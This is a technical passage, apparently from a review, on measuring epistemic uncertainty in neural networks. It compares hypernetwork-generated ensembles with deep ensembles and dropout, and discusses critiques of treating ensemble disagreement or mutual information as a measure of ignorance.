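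The objective's first term, log p(D | θ), is higher for weight sets that fit the training data, and log p(θ) is higher for weight sets that are more plausible under the prior. The average of −log q(θ) is the entropy of the generator's output, which grows as the weight sets spread out. Krueger and colleagues note that only the entropy term encourages spread. Without it, the generator would maximize the objective by returning the single most probable weight set for every noise input.

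An example with one weight shows how the entropy term balances the data and prior terms. Suppose the true posterior is a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the generator's bell curve has the same centre and a standard deviation of s. Apart from constants, the data and prior terms contribute −s²/0.02 and the entropy contributes log s. Their sum is highest at s = 0.1, which matches the true posterior. Without the entropy term, it would be highest at s = 0, and the generator would always produce the weight 2.

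The entropy term is also the hardest to compute, because it requires the probability density of each weight set the generator produces. In an ordinary network, many noise vectors could lead to the same weights, and one would have to integrate over all of them. Krueger and colleagues therefore make the generator invertible, so that each weight set comes from exactly one noise vector. The density is then

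q(θ) = p(z) / |det ∂h/∂z|

where the determinant measures how much the generator h stretches the space around z. If it stretches a region to twice its volume, the density there halves. They build the generator from "coupling layers", which are steps designed to make this factor cheap to calculate.

Size is another obstacle. A layer that connects 800 units to 800 others has 640,000 weights, and a hypernetwork with 200 units in its last hidden layer would need 128 million weights of its own to produce them. Krueger and colleagues write the incoming weights of unit j as

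θ_j = g_j · v_j / ‖v_j‖

A hypernetwork can generate only the scale factor g_j for each unit, while the direction v_j is learned in the usual way. This reduces the number of outputs, for example from 640,000 to 800. All members then share the same directions and differ only in the strength and sign of each unit's response. On a one-dimensional regression problem, generating only the scale factors gave very similar results to generating every weight.

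To show that the generator can find more than one solution, they used a primary network that predicts a·b·x and data in which y equals x plus noise. Any pair with ab = 1 fits, and a prior that favours small weights leaves two best solutions, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. A single bell curve for each weight can centre on only one of them, but the hypernetwork put substantial probability on both, so it can represent a posterior with two peaks. However, both solutions multiply x by 1, so they make the same prediction for every input, as networks with swapped hidden units do. Finding the second solution therefore adds nothing to the disagreement between predictions.

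In the classification experiments, a more flexible generator helped when data were scarce. With 5,000 training digits, a generator without coupling layers, which is equivalent to independent bell curves, reached 90.91% accuracy. Twelve coupling layers raised this to 96.51%, compared with 95.52% for dropout. With the full data sets, the differences were small. The hypernetwork reached 98.63% on MNIST and 74.90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.73% and 74.08% for dropout.

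The uncertainty results were mixed. For networks trained on digits and shown letters, the AUROC was 0.90 for the hypernetwork, 0.98 for dropout and 0.81 for a single ordinary network. When Krueger and colleagues left one digit at a time out of training and used mutual information to detect it, dropout did better than the hypernetwork on seven of the ten digits. The hypernetwork did better on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Its disagreement rose strongly as the alterations grew, while dropout's did not. None of these experiments measured calibration or included a deep ensemble.

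### Estimating the divergence from samples

Scale factors leave most of the primary network's weights fixed. Pawlowski, Brock and colleagues (2017) proposed *Bayes by Hypernet* in *Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* to remove this restriction. For each layer, they use an ordinary fully connected network to generate all the weights. Each generator defines an *implicit distribution*, which is easy to sample from but has no computable density. The ELBO equals the fit to the data minus the divergence between q and the prior, and they estimate that divergence from samples.

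They first tried training a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell generated weights from draws from the prior. This worked badly, so they compared distances instead. For n generated values of a weight and m draws from the prior,

KL ≈ (1/n) Σ log(distance to nearest prior draw / distance to nearest other generated value) + log(m/(n − 1))

If the generated values bunch together, the distance in the denominator is small and the penalty is large. One test of the estimate used independent Gaussian distributions, for which the exact divergence is known. Training with the exact divergence gave a mean entropy of 59% of the maximum on unfamiliar images, compared with 54% for the distance estimate and 5% for the discriminator.

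Pawlowski and colleagues apply the formula to each weight separately, which ignores dependence between weights. If the prior treats weights as independent, the true divergence is the sum of the separate divergences plus a penalty for any dependence in q. Without that penalty, a generator can make all its weights vary together without being penalised. The check could not reveal this problem because it used independent bell curves, which have no dependence to penalise. In the version they compared with other methods, a single random number determined a whole layer's weights, so strong dependence was unavoidable. They present the correlated weights as a sign of a richer posterior, but some of the correlation may come from the generator's design and the divergence estimate.

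Their comparison used a small network on MNIST digits, with letters as the unfamiliar images. It also used ResNet-32, a much deeper network, on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unfamiliar. They scaled entropy to a maximum of 1 and reported the area under its cumulative curve. One minus this area is the mean entropy, and the table shows it for familiar and unfamiliar images as a percentage of the maximum.

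| Method | Digits: error (%) | Digits: entropy (%) | Digits: minutes | Photographs: error (%) | Photographs: entropy (%) | Photographs: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.80 | 1 / 29 | 12 | 13.58 | 17 / 32 | 88 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.49 | 1 / 35 | 45 | 10.18 | 23 / 45 | 863 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.47 | 1 / 42 | 20 | 24.74 | 54 / 65 | 103 |
| Independent bell curves | 0.72 | 3 / 59 | 48 | 13.78 | 35 / 56 | 176 |
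| Bayes by Hypernet | 0.56 | 3 / 52 | 192 | 13.62 | 32 / 49 | 132 |

Whether a hypernetwork saves time over an ensemble depends on the size of the primary network. On the small digit network, generating the weights took most of the computation, and the hypernetwork took four times as long as the ensemble. On ResNet-32, it took 1.5 times as long as a single network and less than a sixth as long as the ensemble. But the hypernetwork was no more accurate than the single network, while the ensemble made a quarter fewer errors.

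High entropy on unfamiliar photographs is useful only if entropy stays low on familiar ones. The difference was 17 percentage points for the hypernetwork and 22 for the ensemble. Independent bell curves, the simplest posterior in the comparison, did better than the hypernetwork by this measure on both data sets. Pawlowski and colleagues conclude that it is an open question whether richer approximations always lead to better results. The hypernetwork's clearest success was on adversarial images, where its accuracy generally fell most slowly. The researchers left deep ensembles out of that test because their ensembles had trained on adversarial examples.

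### Spreading the codes instead of the weights

Ratzlaff and Li (2019), in *HyperGAN*, gave up estimating the divergence of the weights altogether. Their generator works in stages:

1. Draw 256 random numbers.
2. Pass them through a small network, the *mixer*, which outputs a separate code for each layer of the primary network. A code has 128 numbers in the digit experiments and 256 in the photograph experiments.
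3. Pass each code through its own generator, which outputs all the weights of that layer.
4. Classify a batch of training images with these weights, and use the errors to adjust the generators and the mixer.

Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the layers' weights have to fit together. The mixer helps by producing the codes for all the layers from the same random draw, which lets them carry matching information. If the codes were unrelated, every possible version of one layer would have to work with every possible version of the next.

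The classification loss doesn't encourage variety among the generated networks, so Ratzlaff and Li add a discriminator, an idea borrowed from generative adversarial networks. The discriminator learns to distinguish the mixer's codes from samples of a normal distribution, while the mixer learns to make them indistinguishable, which keeps the codes spread out. Ratzlaff and Li tried applying the discriminator directly to the weights but found it difficult, because the weights are so numerous and lack the regular structure of an image. Spreading out the codes doesn't guarantee different networks, since a generator could still turn different codes into nearly the same weights.

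The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| Method | MNIST | MNIST, 5,000 examples | CIFAR-10, five classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperGAN, 1 network | 98.64 | 96.69 | 84.50 | 76.32 |
| HyperGAN, 10 networks | 99.22 | 97.33 | 85.54 | 77.52 |
| HyperGAN, 100 networks | 99.31 | 97.71 | 85.81 | 77.71 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.73 | 95.58 | 84.00 | 72.75 |
| One conventionally trained network | 99.14 | 97.09 | 83.84 | 74.79 |

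A generated network works well without further training, which is an achievement when a generator has to produce every weight. But averaging a hundred of them adds only 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and the comparison doesn't include an ensemble of separately trained networks. The dropout row also warrants caution. Its figures for MNIST and for 5,000 examples are identical to those Krueger and colleagues had published, but its CIFAR-10 figure, 72.75%, is identical to their result for a network trained without dropout, whereas their dropout network scored 74.08%.

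Ratzlaff and Li then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the discriminator, accuracy stayed the same but the generated weights became less varied. Without the mixer, training made little progress at first and then reached a similar accuracy, with much less variety. With both removed, the generator produced a very narrow range of networks. Even in the full system, variety fell as training continued, so they suggest stopping once accuracy levels off.

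The HyperGAN paper measures variety by how much the length of each layer's weight vector varies between networks, which is a weak measure. On MNIST, the first layer's length had a standard deviation of 21% of its mean in HyperGAN and 1% in separately trained networks, and the paper concludes that HyperGAN's networks are far more diverse. But vectors of the same length can point in different directions, and length can change without affecting any prediction. In this kind of network, doubling a layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output the same. The MNIST pattern also did not hold on CIFAR-10, where the length varied by 23% between separately trained networks.

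The HyperGAN paper tested digit networks on images of letters, and photograph networks on the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training. On these unfamiliar images, HyperGAN's predictions had higher entropy than those of the other methods, including a conventional ensemble. The paper plotted this entropy but gave no AUROC or calibration score, so it is unclear how much better HyperGAN tells familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

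HyperGAN's adversarial tests used digits altered until a whole ensemble misclassified them. On these digits, a newly generated HyperGAN ensemble of the same size had higher entropy than a conventional ensemble. Being able to generate new members is an advantage, but it made the comparison uneven, because the conventional ensemble faced images designed against its own members. Even so, images that fooled one generated network also fooled 50% to 70% of 500 others. An attacker who knows the generator can also target many weight draws at once. When Krueger and colleagues calculated their attack from 32 draws instead of one, accuracy fell further, although the altered images also became easier to detect.

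### Generating a diffusion model

The designs so far generate classifiers or small regression networks. In *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) generate the weights of a *diffusion model*, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Given an incomplete measurement, such as a scan from too few angles, it produces a different plausible image on each run. Their system, HyperDM, uses a hypernetwork to turn eight random numbers into a full set of diffusion-model weights. It draws several weight sets and makes many images with each. It then splits each pixel's variance in the usual way, counting differences between the weight sets' average images as epistemic uncertainty and differences among images from the same weight set as aleatoric. This doesn't require assuming that a weight set's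 predictions follow a bell curve, because their spread is measured directly from the images.

The training loss is the diffusion model's usual squared error, calculated with newly generated weights at each step, and it has no prior or entropy term. Chan and colleagues argue that the weights do not collapse to one solution because many weight sets give plausible predictions, especially when there is little data. This explains why varied weights would not raise the loss, but it does not explain why training would produce them.

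They tested the split on points from a sine curve with added noise. With true noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, the aleatoric estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64, which is close except at the lowest level. The epistemic estimates fell as the training set grew, as they should:

| Training examples | HyperDM: epistemic variance | Bayesian network: epistemic variance | HyperDM: CRPS | Bayesian network: CRPS |
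|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000192 | 0.091 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.000022 | 0.071 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.000012 | 0.050 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 0.000002 | 0.012 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions that compares the whole predicted distribution with the true value. Lower scores are better. With 200 or more examples, HyperDM predicted much better than the Bayesian network. With 100 examples, it predicted slightly worse, yet HyperDM's epistemic variance was more than 400 times smaller, so its members agreed closely even though their predictions were poor.

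The smallest estimates may not reflect differences between the weight sets at all. Chan and colleagues used ten weight sets and averaged 10,000 predictions from each. The averages from ten identical networks would still differ slightly, with a variance of about the noise variance divided by 10,000, which is one to two millionths here. The estimate for 800 examples, 1.8 millionths, falls within that range.

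The practical tests were reconstructing lung CT images from 45 noisy views and forecasting surface temperatures over North America six hours ahead. The comparison included ten separately trained diffusion models, which makes it one of the fairest tests of a hypernetwork against an ensemble. PSNR measures the accuracy of the average image in decibels, and higher is better. The times are for the CT task.

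| Method | Training (minutes) | 1,000 predictions (minutes) | CT: PSNR | CT: CRPS | Weather: PSNR | Weather: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 47.0 | 3.7 | 30.25 | 0.023 | 31.34 | 0.034 |
| Ten separate models | 441.1 | 3.3 | 34.95 | 0.010 | 32.83 | 0.013 |
| HyperDM | 48.5 | 3.2 | 35.16 | 0.010 | 33.15 | 0.012 |

HyperDM matched the ensemble's predictions with about a ninth of the training time, though the ensemble scored slightly better on structural similarity in the CT images. This is the strongest evidence that a hypernetwork saves training time. Prediction took about as long with either method, as expected when every member has to run.

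The good CRPS applies to all the predictions together and does not test epistemic uncertainty separately. To test it, Chan and colleagues altered one image for each task. When they added metal implants along the spine in a CT scan, both HyperDM and the ensemble showed high epistemic uncertainty there, while dropout did not. When they added a hot spot over north-eastern Canada to a temperature map, HyperDM identified it most clearly, while dropout marked parts of the central United States instead. With four weight sets or fewer, HyperDM's uncertainty was too low around the hot spot and too high elsewhere, so members that take little compute to generate are useful here. But two altered images are only illustrations and cannot establish the rate of missed anomalies or false alarms.

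### Designs from 2026

A hypernetwork that produces every weight grows with its primary network, which becomes impractical for large vision models. Jagtap and colleagues' driving system therefore generates only the weights of the decoder, the last part of the network, which draws the overhead map. All ensemble members share one encoder, which processes the camera images and combines them across vehicles. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, every decoder receives the same faulty description.

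Their hypernetwork takes a summary of the current scene (the combined camera features averaged over the map) instead of random noise. It outputs a mean and a variance for each decoder weight, and the system draws ten weight sets from these bell curves. Replacing the scene summary with random noise reduced the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas from 61.4% to 58.4% and raised the ECE from 0.0140 to 0.0158. The scene-dependent weights therefore help, but the posterior is once again a set of independent bell curves.

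Jagtap and colleagues claim that their hypernetwork beats dropout on ECE, Brier score and NLL, but only their ECE results fully support this. On the other two scores, the hypernetwork won only at a dropout rate of 0.7 and lost at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They also note that their epistemic and aleatoric maps are both bright at vehicle edges. Some overlap is inevitable, because the map they call aleatoric shows total entropy.

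Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, makes the weights of a small regression network depend on its input. At each layer, a hypernetwork takes either the original input or the previous layer's output and produces a mean and variance for every weight. The training objective is a version of the ELBO. The weight distribution is meant to broaden as inputs move away from the training data, but the loss is computed only on training inputs, so it cannot enforce this.

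Haq compared squared error with predicted variance, and treats a slope of 1 between them as ideal. On a data set of aircraft-wing noise, with training on the middle range of sound frequencies and testing on the extremes as well, the version that reads the previous layer had a slope of 1.00. A deep ensemble's was 9.74, meaning that its errors grew much faster than its variance. The result is less impressive than it looks, because Haq averages the squared errors of the individual sampled predictions ŷ_k:

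mean of (ŷ_k − y)² = variance of the ŷ_k + (mean prediction − y)²

The predicted variance is therefore part of the error it is compared with, and any method with a large enough variance will have a slope near 1. At the extreme frequencies, the FDN's variance rose by 28.5 and its error by 28.8, so the squared error of its mean prediction rose by about 0.3, far less than its variance. The ensemble's variance hardly rose while its error rose by 0.8, so it was overconfident.

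CRPS does not have this flaw, and its results are mixed. On the wing data, the shift worsened CRPS by about the same amount for both methods, 0.36 for the FDN and 0.35 for the ensemble. The FDN's CRPS worsened more than the ensemble's on power-plant output (0.26 against 0.07) and less on the heating needs of buildings (0.01 against 0.05). Haq gave every method about 1,000 parameters in total and the same number of training updates, so each of the ensemble's ten members trained for a tenth of the usual time. This is a fair test at equal compute, but it removes the extra computation that ensembles rely on.

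Jones, Safta and colleagues (2026), in *Applied bifidelity material response model construction and uncertainty quantification*, return to sampling from a learned posterior, for models of how materials respond to loads. They have few experimental measurements and many cheaper simulations, and their primary network has a shared first part with separate outputs for the two kinds of data. Their sampling hypernetwork reaches a weight set by a random walk instead of a single pass:

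w_(k+1) = w_k + Δτ · f(w_k) + √(2Δτ) · ξ

Here f is a learned drift that pushes the weights towards more probable values, ξ is fresh random noise, and Δτ is the step size. Jones and colleagues train the drift with the ELBO, so the objective again includes the entropy. Their additions include convex drift models, which ensure that the walk converges. They report better predictions and more reliable uncertainty when data are limited. But if the energy function behind the drift is convex, the distribution has only one peak, so the guarantee of convergence would rule out the several-peaked posteriors that motivated the earlier designs.

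### Networks, baselines and scores

The experiments differ so much in scale and scoring that a success for one design says little about the others.

| Design | Largest primary network | Comparison with separately trained networks | Test of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian hypernetworks | Four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | None | AUROC |
| Bayes by Hypernet | ResNet-32 | Ensemble more accurate | Mean entropy |
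| HyperGAN | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers | Entropy only | Entropy |
| HyperDM | Image network for 128 × 128 pixels | About equal in quality | CRPS and two altered images |
| Hyper-V2X | Decoder of a driving model | None | ECE, Brier score and NLL |
| FDN | About 1,000 parameters | Mixed, at equal training cost | CRPS and error against variance |

Only the driving system has a direct calibration score. High entropy on unfamiliar images is not a substitute, because a method can also produce it by being less certain about everything. Dropout did this on the photographs in the test by Pawlowski and colleagues.

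These results also come from the people who proposed the designs, who had more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. Pawlowski and colleagues found that their versions of several competing methods did better on MNIST than an earlier paper had reported, and they warn that reliable comparisons need more careful tuning. Haq provides a partial outside check by including a more conventional baseline hypernetwork, whose weight distribution does not depend on the input. This hypernetwork's CRPS worsened about as much as the ensemble's on the wing data, but much more on the power-plant data (0.28 against 0.07) and the heating data (0.45 against 0.05).

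## The case against reading disagreement as ignorance

Disagreement between networks is a good measure of ignorance only if they disagree because the training data don't determine the answer. Sceptics point out that disagreement also depends on how the networks were trained, and that some kinds of ignorance produce no disagreement. Most of them accept that averaging several networks improves predictions, but they object to treating disagreement as a measure of what the model doesn't know.

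### One larger network in place of several

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one member, so its advantage over that member might come from the extra capacity. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) therefore asked whether an ensemble has any advantage over a single larger network of the same accuracy.

The study used five training runs of each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and combined the runs into ensembles of four or five. It then tested the ensembles on shifted images of the same classes. Some were new photographs collected by the original procedure, some came from a different source, and some had artificial blur, fog or noise.

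Their main measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Like entropy, it gives an exact split of the total uncertainty:

1 − Σ p̄_k² = Σ Var(p_k) + average over members of (1 − Σ p_k²)

The left side is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which is zero when that prediction is certain. If one member predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99, the left side is 0.50, of which 0.48 comes from disagreement and 0.02 from the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information and reached the same conclusions.

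If disagreement provides extra information about unfamiliar data, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even when the ensemble members are equally uncertain about both. Abe and colleagues found that disagreement was higher on shifted images overall. But when they compared images on which the average member was equally uncertain, the difference shrank to about 1% in their main examples. In most other cases it was either a few percent or not statistically significant. A few artificially corrupted data sets showed larger differences, but not consistently across network designs.

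A true posterior can behave differently from an ensemble. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose posterior can be calculated exactly, to 25 points from one region. Its posterior variance was much higher outside that region, even at equal levels of noise. They conclude that ensemble members should not be read as posterior samples. They take no position on whether the ensemble's average approximates the Bayesian average, a claim that Wilson and Izmailov defend.

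The variance does have an exact meaning in terms of the Brier score:

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = Σ Var(p_k)

Suppose A is correct in the 99/1 against 1/99 case. The two members' Brier scores, summed over classes, are 0.00 and 1.96, with a mean of 0.98. The ensemble's score is 0.50, so averaging the predictions lowers the score by 0.48, which equals the variance of the members' predictions. The reduction is the same if B is correct. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps on each input.

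Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network helps on the same inputs. For each image, they calculated how much an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, each improved on one ResNet-18.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the ensemble | 94.26% | 86.10% |
| Accuracy of the single wide network | 94.28% | 86.26% |
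| Brier score, about equal for both | 0.084 | 0.210 |
| Correlation between their improvements | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The two methods mostly improved the same predictions. Their improvements were about as similar as those of two equally accurate ensembles or two equally accurate single networks.

Abe and colleagues also tested robustness. For single networks, accuracy on shifted images closely follows a nearly straight-line relation with accuracy on familiar images. A method is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted images than this line predicts. Using 137 existing CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models as well as their own, they found that ensembles fell on the same line as single networks. Results were similar for NLL and Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed different designs. ECE was a partial exception, because ensembles had some advantage on CIFAR-10.1.

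Defenders of ensembles can accept these results and still find disagreement useful. If it marks the inputs on which a better model would do better, it measures something close to reducible ignorance. It also identifies inputs on which members confidently contradict each other, such as when one gives two classes probabilities of 99% and 1% and another gives them 1% and 99%. The members' average uncertainty would miss these conflicts. But the results do show that, once the members' own uncertainty is known, disagreement is a poor basis for deciding whether an input comes from a shifted source.

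They also leave open what happens with entirely unfamiliar classes, because all the shifted images had a correct label among the options. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the ensemble did better on such classes, but this doesn't settle the dispute because the benchmark did not include a larger network of matching accuracy. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

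### Two regions and a coin

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and it is usually measured by mutual information. Young (2026) raises a more basic objection in the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proving that this definition and this measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses inputs from two regions. In region 0, each label is a separate toss of a fair coin. In region 1, a single earlier toss decided every label, so they are either all heads or all tails. All the training data come from region 0, and the model has to predict a label in region 1.

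The training data contain no information about the earlier toss, so the best prediction is 50/50. Anyone who knew the result of that toss would know the label, so the whole 1 bit of uncertainty counts as epistemic under the mutual-information measure. One example from region 1 would remove that uncertainty, but a million more from region 0 would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data would reduce, so if "more data" means more of the same data, this uncertainty isn't epistemic.

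Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove ("sample-reducible") and a part that only a different source of data would remove ("mechanism-reducible"). For example, if a drug being tested in adults works differently in children, enrolling more adults may not help, and the researchers can't tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty which patients to recruit.

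One could reply that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data. Young agrees that this removes the contradiction, but argues that common practice relies on the narrower meaning. Active-learning systems often respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the same source, and researchers often validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows. The criticism of those practices is fair, but it applies less to referral, where a doctor needs to know that the model is ignorant and may not care what data would help.

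The example is also extreme in having no training data from region 1. In a noisier version, labels in region 1 match the earlier toss 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty there starts at 0.53 bits, and ten examples from region 1 reduce it to less than 0.01 bits. If a small share of the training data comes from region 1, the uncertainty eventually disappears, but only once the training set is large enough to contain at least a few such examples. If one in 10,000 examples comes from region 1, a training set of 1,000 would usually contain none.

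More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty when it is measured by mutual information. Suppose two fair coins are tossed separately, and the task is to predict the second. Knowing the first doesn't help, so the mutual information is zero. Now a sensor reports whether the two coins match. The second coin is still 50/50, but knowing the first would now reveal it, so the mutual information rises to 1 bit. In a Gaussian-process example, Young also found that the epistemic term at a point outside the training region gradually rose by 25% as the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32.

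### When training removes the disagreement

Ensemble disagreement can miss the uncertainty in the coin example entirely. Young considers networks trained on many simulated tasks, each with its own hidden toss. About half the tasks have heads in region 1 and half have tails, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is 50/50. Because every well-trained member learns that prediction, the disagreement falls to zero.

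Young tested this on the noisier version with ensembles of eight small networks. Their mutual information, converted to bits, fell from 0.33 after 10 training steps to 0.0005 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.53. Members drawn from the true posterior would have correctly disagreed, some predicting 90% heads and others 90% tails.

The ensemble's total uncertainty is still right in this case, because a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. A system that referred cases based on total uncertainty would refer this one, while a system that used only disagreement would treat it as ordinary randomness and answer it. The result applies most directly to networks trained across many tasks, where the training objective determines the best prediction in region 1. A typical deep ensemble trains on one data set, which may not determine the prediction there at all.

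### The scale of the starting weights

Young analyses that second situation using a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the set an ensemble member reaches depends on its initial weights.

For example, each member of an ensemble might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be trained on a single example with inputs (1, 0) and label 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because the second input is zero. For a new input of (1, 2), each member predicts 3 + 2w₂, so the predictions differ only because w₂ started at different random values. If those starting values have a standard deviation of α, the variance of the predictions is 4α².

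For any linear model of this kind, with noiseless labels, the variance between members at a new input x is

α²‖P_N x‖²

Here P_N x is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training inputs, and ‖P_N x‖ is its length. In the example, P_N x is (0, 2), and its squared length is 4. A Bayesian whose prior gives every weight a standard deviation of τ would calculate a posterior variance of

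τ²‖P_N x‖²

The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the posterior variance. If α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the ensemble understates the variance a hundredfold, giving 0.04 instead of 4. Its 95% interval for the prediction runs from 2.6 to 3.4, while the correct interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9. With α = 10, it would overstate the variance a hundredfold. Developers usually choose the starting scale so that training works well, without reference to a prior. In experiments with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 members, Young found that the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

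Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is too strong for this model. The ensemble's variance is the posterior variance multiplied by a constant, so both rank inputs in the same order. A hospital that referred the 5% of scans with the highest disagreement would refer the same scans if it used the posterior variance. The scaling error matters when the variance sets the width of an interval, when a fixed threshold decides referral, or when someone compares epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

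Getting the ranking right also depends on a prior that treats all weights alike. Suppose background knowledge fixes one weight to within 0.1 but another only to within 10. An ensemble with the same starting scale for both would give equal variance to equal changes in the corresponding inputs, although the second weight is far less certain.

### Adding a fixed random function

When α equals τ, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance agree exactly. This is a case of a more general result, which Young calls "sample-then-optimize", from Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It concerns linear regression with bell-curve noise of variance σ² and a bell-curve prior of variance λ on each weight. To produce a member, one draws a weight set θ̃ from the prior, adds fresh random noise to every training label, and finds the weights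 θ that minimise

Σ (ỹ_i − θ·x_i)² + (σ²/λ)‖θ − θ̃‖²

where ỹ_i are the noisy labels. The first term fits the data, and the second keeps the weights close to the random draw. Osband and colleagues prove that the solution is an exact sample from the posterior. Repeating the procedure gives an ensemble whose disagreement has the right size as well as the right order.

Deep networks are not linear, and their starting weights have two roles, because they affect how well training works as well as how much the members differ. Osband and colleagues separate these roles by giving each member a second network that never trains:

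1. Draw random starting weights for the member's trainable network.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the training data, either by adding noise to the labels or by resampling the examples.
3. Draw another random network and fix its weights. This is the member's *prior function*.
4. Train the first network so that the sum of the two networks' outputs fits the perturbed data.
5. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

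Suppose two prior functions output 1 and −2 for a training input whose label is 5. The trainable networks learn to output about 4 and 7, so both sums are close to 5. For an input far from the training data, the prior functions might output 3 and −3. Training did not adjust the trainable networks to cancel that difference, so the ensemble members will usually disagree.

Osband and colleagues developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. If a program has never received a reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in situations the program has never encountered. The members agree, so nothing encourages the program to explore. With prior functions, some members will predict a reward in those situations, and the program will explore them.

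Their simplest test was a grid in which only one sequence of moves out of 2^N led to a reward, and each step towards it carried a small penalty. Among their variants, only ensembles with prior functions could solve large grids, up to N = 60, and the learning time grew roughly with N³. Penalising changes from the starting weights had little or no benefit. In a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, only the ensemble with prior functions earned any positive reward.

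These experiments are good evidence that prior functions create useful disagreement where data are missing, but they measured reward, not calibration. Osband and colleagues describe the linear proof as a "sanity check" and don't claim exact posterior samples for deep networks. Users also have to choose the scale of the prior functions, which affected the results. The method therefore keeps Young's arbitrary constant but makes it an explicit assumption about the problem instead of a side effect of training.

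A measure of ignorance should shrink as evidence accumulates, and some other ways of producing ensemble members fail this simpler test. Osband and colleagues prove that with dropout at a fixed rate, the spread of predictions is the same whether the training data contain each observation once or a thousand times.

### What mutual information measures

Even with perfect posterior samples, one has to choose how to measure their spread. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Lisa Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have and show that mutual information lacks several of them.

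One such property is that complete ignorance should get the highest value. Suppose someone has to predict the toss of a coin that may be biased. If every probability of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, the usual split gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the person learns that the coin has either two heads or two tails. They know much more than before, but the epistemic uncertainty rises to its maximum of 1 bit.

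The same happens in an ensemble. Five members that give probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% have a mutual information of 0.26 bits, while two members that give 1% and 99% have 0.92 bits. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge. Mutual information also depends on where the hypotheses lie. If the probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.70, the mutual information is 0.04 bits. For the equally wide range from 0.60 to 1.00, it is 0.07 bits.

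The aleatoric part can also be wrong, because it is averaged over the members' current predictions, which may themselves be wrong. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The noise in the images did not depend on how many were used, but the estimated aleatoric uncertainty generally fell as the training set grew. The estimates from smaller training sets therefore included some uncertainty that came from a lack of data.

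In another experiment, they reduced images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels. The ensembles' accuracy collapsed and their aleatoric estimates rose, but the epistemic ones stayed very low. They also trained networks to distinguish tall from wide rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. A deep ensemble split the extra uncertainty between the aleatoric and epistemic parts. A Laplace approximation, which draws members from a bell curve around one trained network's weights, assigned almost all of it to the epistemic part. The inputs were the same, so the split depended on the method. The ensemble's result also fits Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement tends to rise with the members' own uncertainty.

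Mutual information is a good measure of how much one observed label is expected to reveal about which hypothesis is correct. One toss shows whether a coin has two heads or two tails, but it reveals little about a coin whose bias could be anything, so the values of 1 bit and 0.28 bits are correct for this purpose. Wimmer and colleagues note that mutual information entered this field through active learning, where the aim is to choose which example to label next. Referral requires deciding whether to trust a prediction, and how much a label is expected to reveal is not necessarily a good guide to that.

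The entropy-based measure remains in use despite the criticism. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites the criticism but still describes the entropy-based approach as arguably the most common. The range-based measure that Hofman and colleagues tested may be a better choice, since it was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Learning uncertainty by minimising a loss

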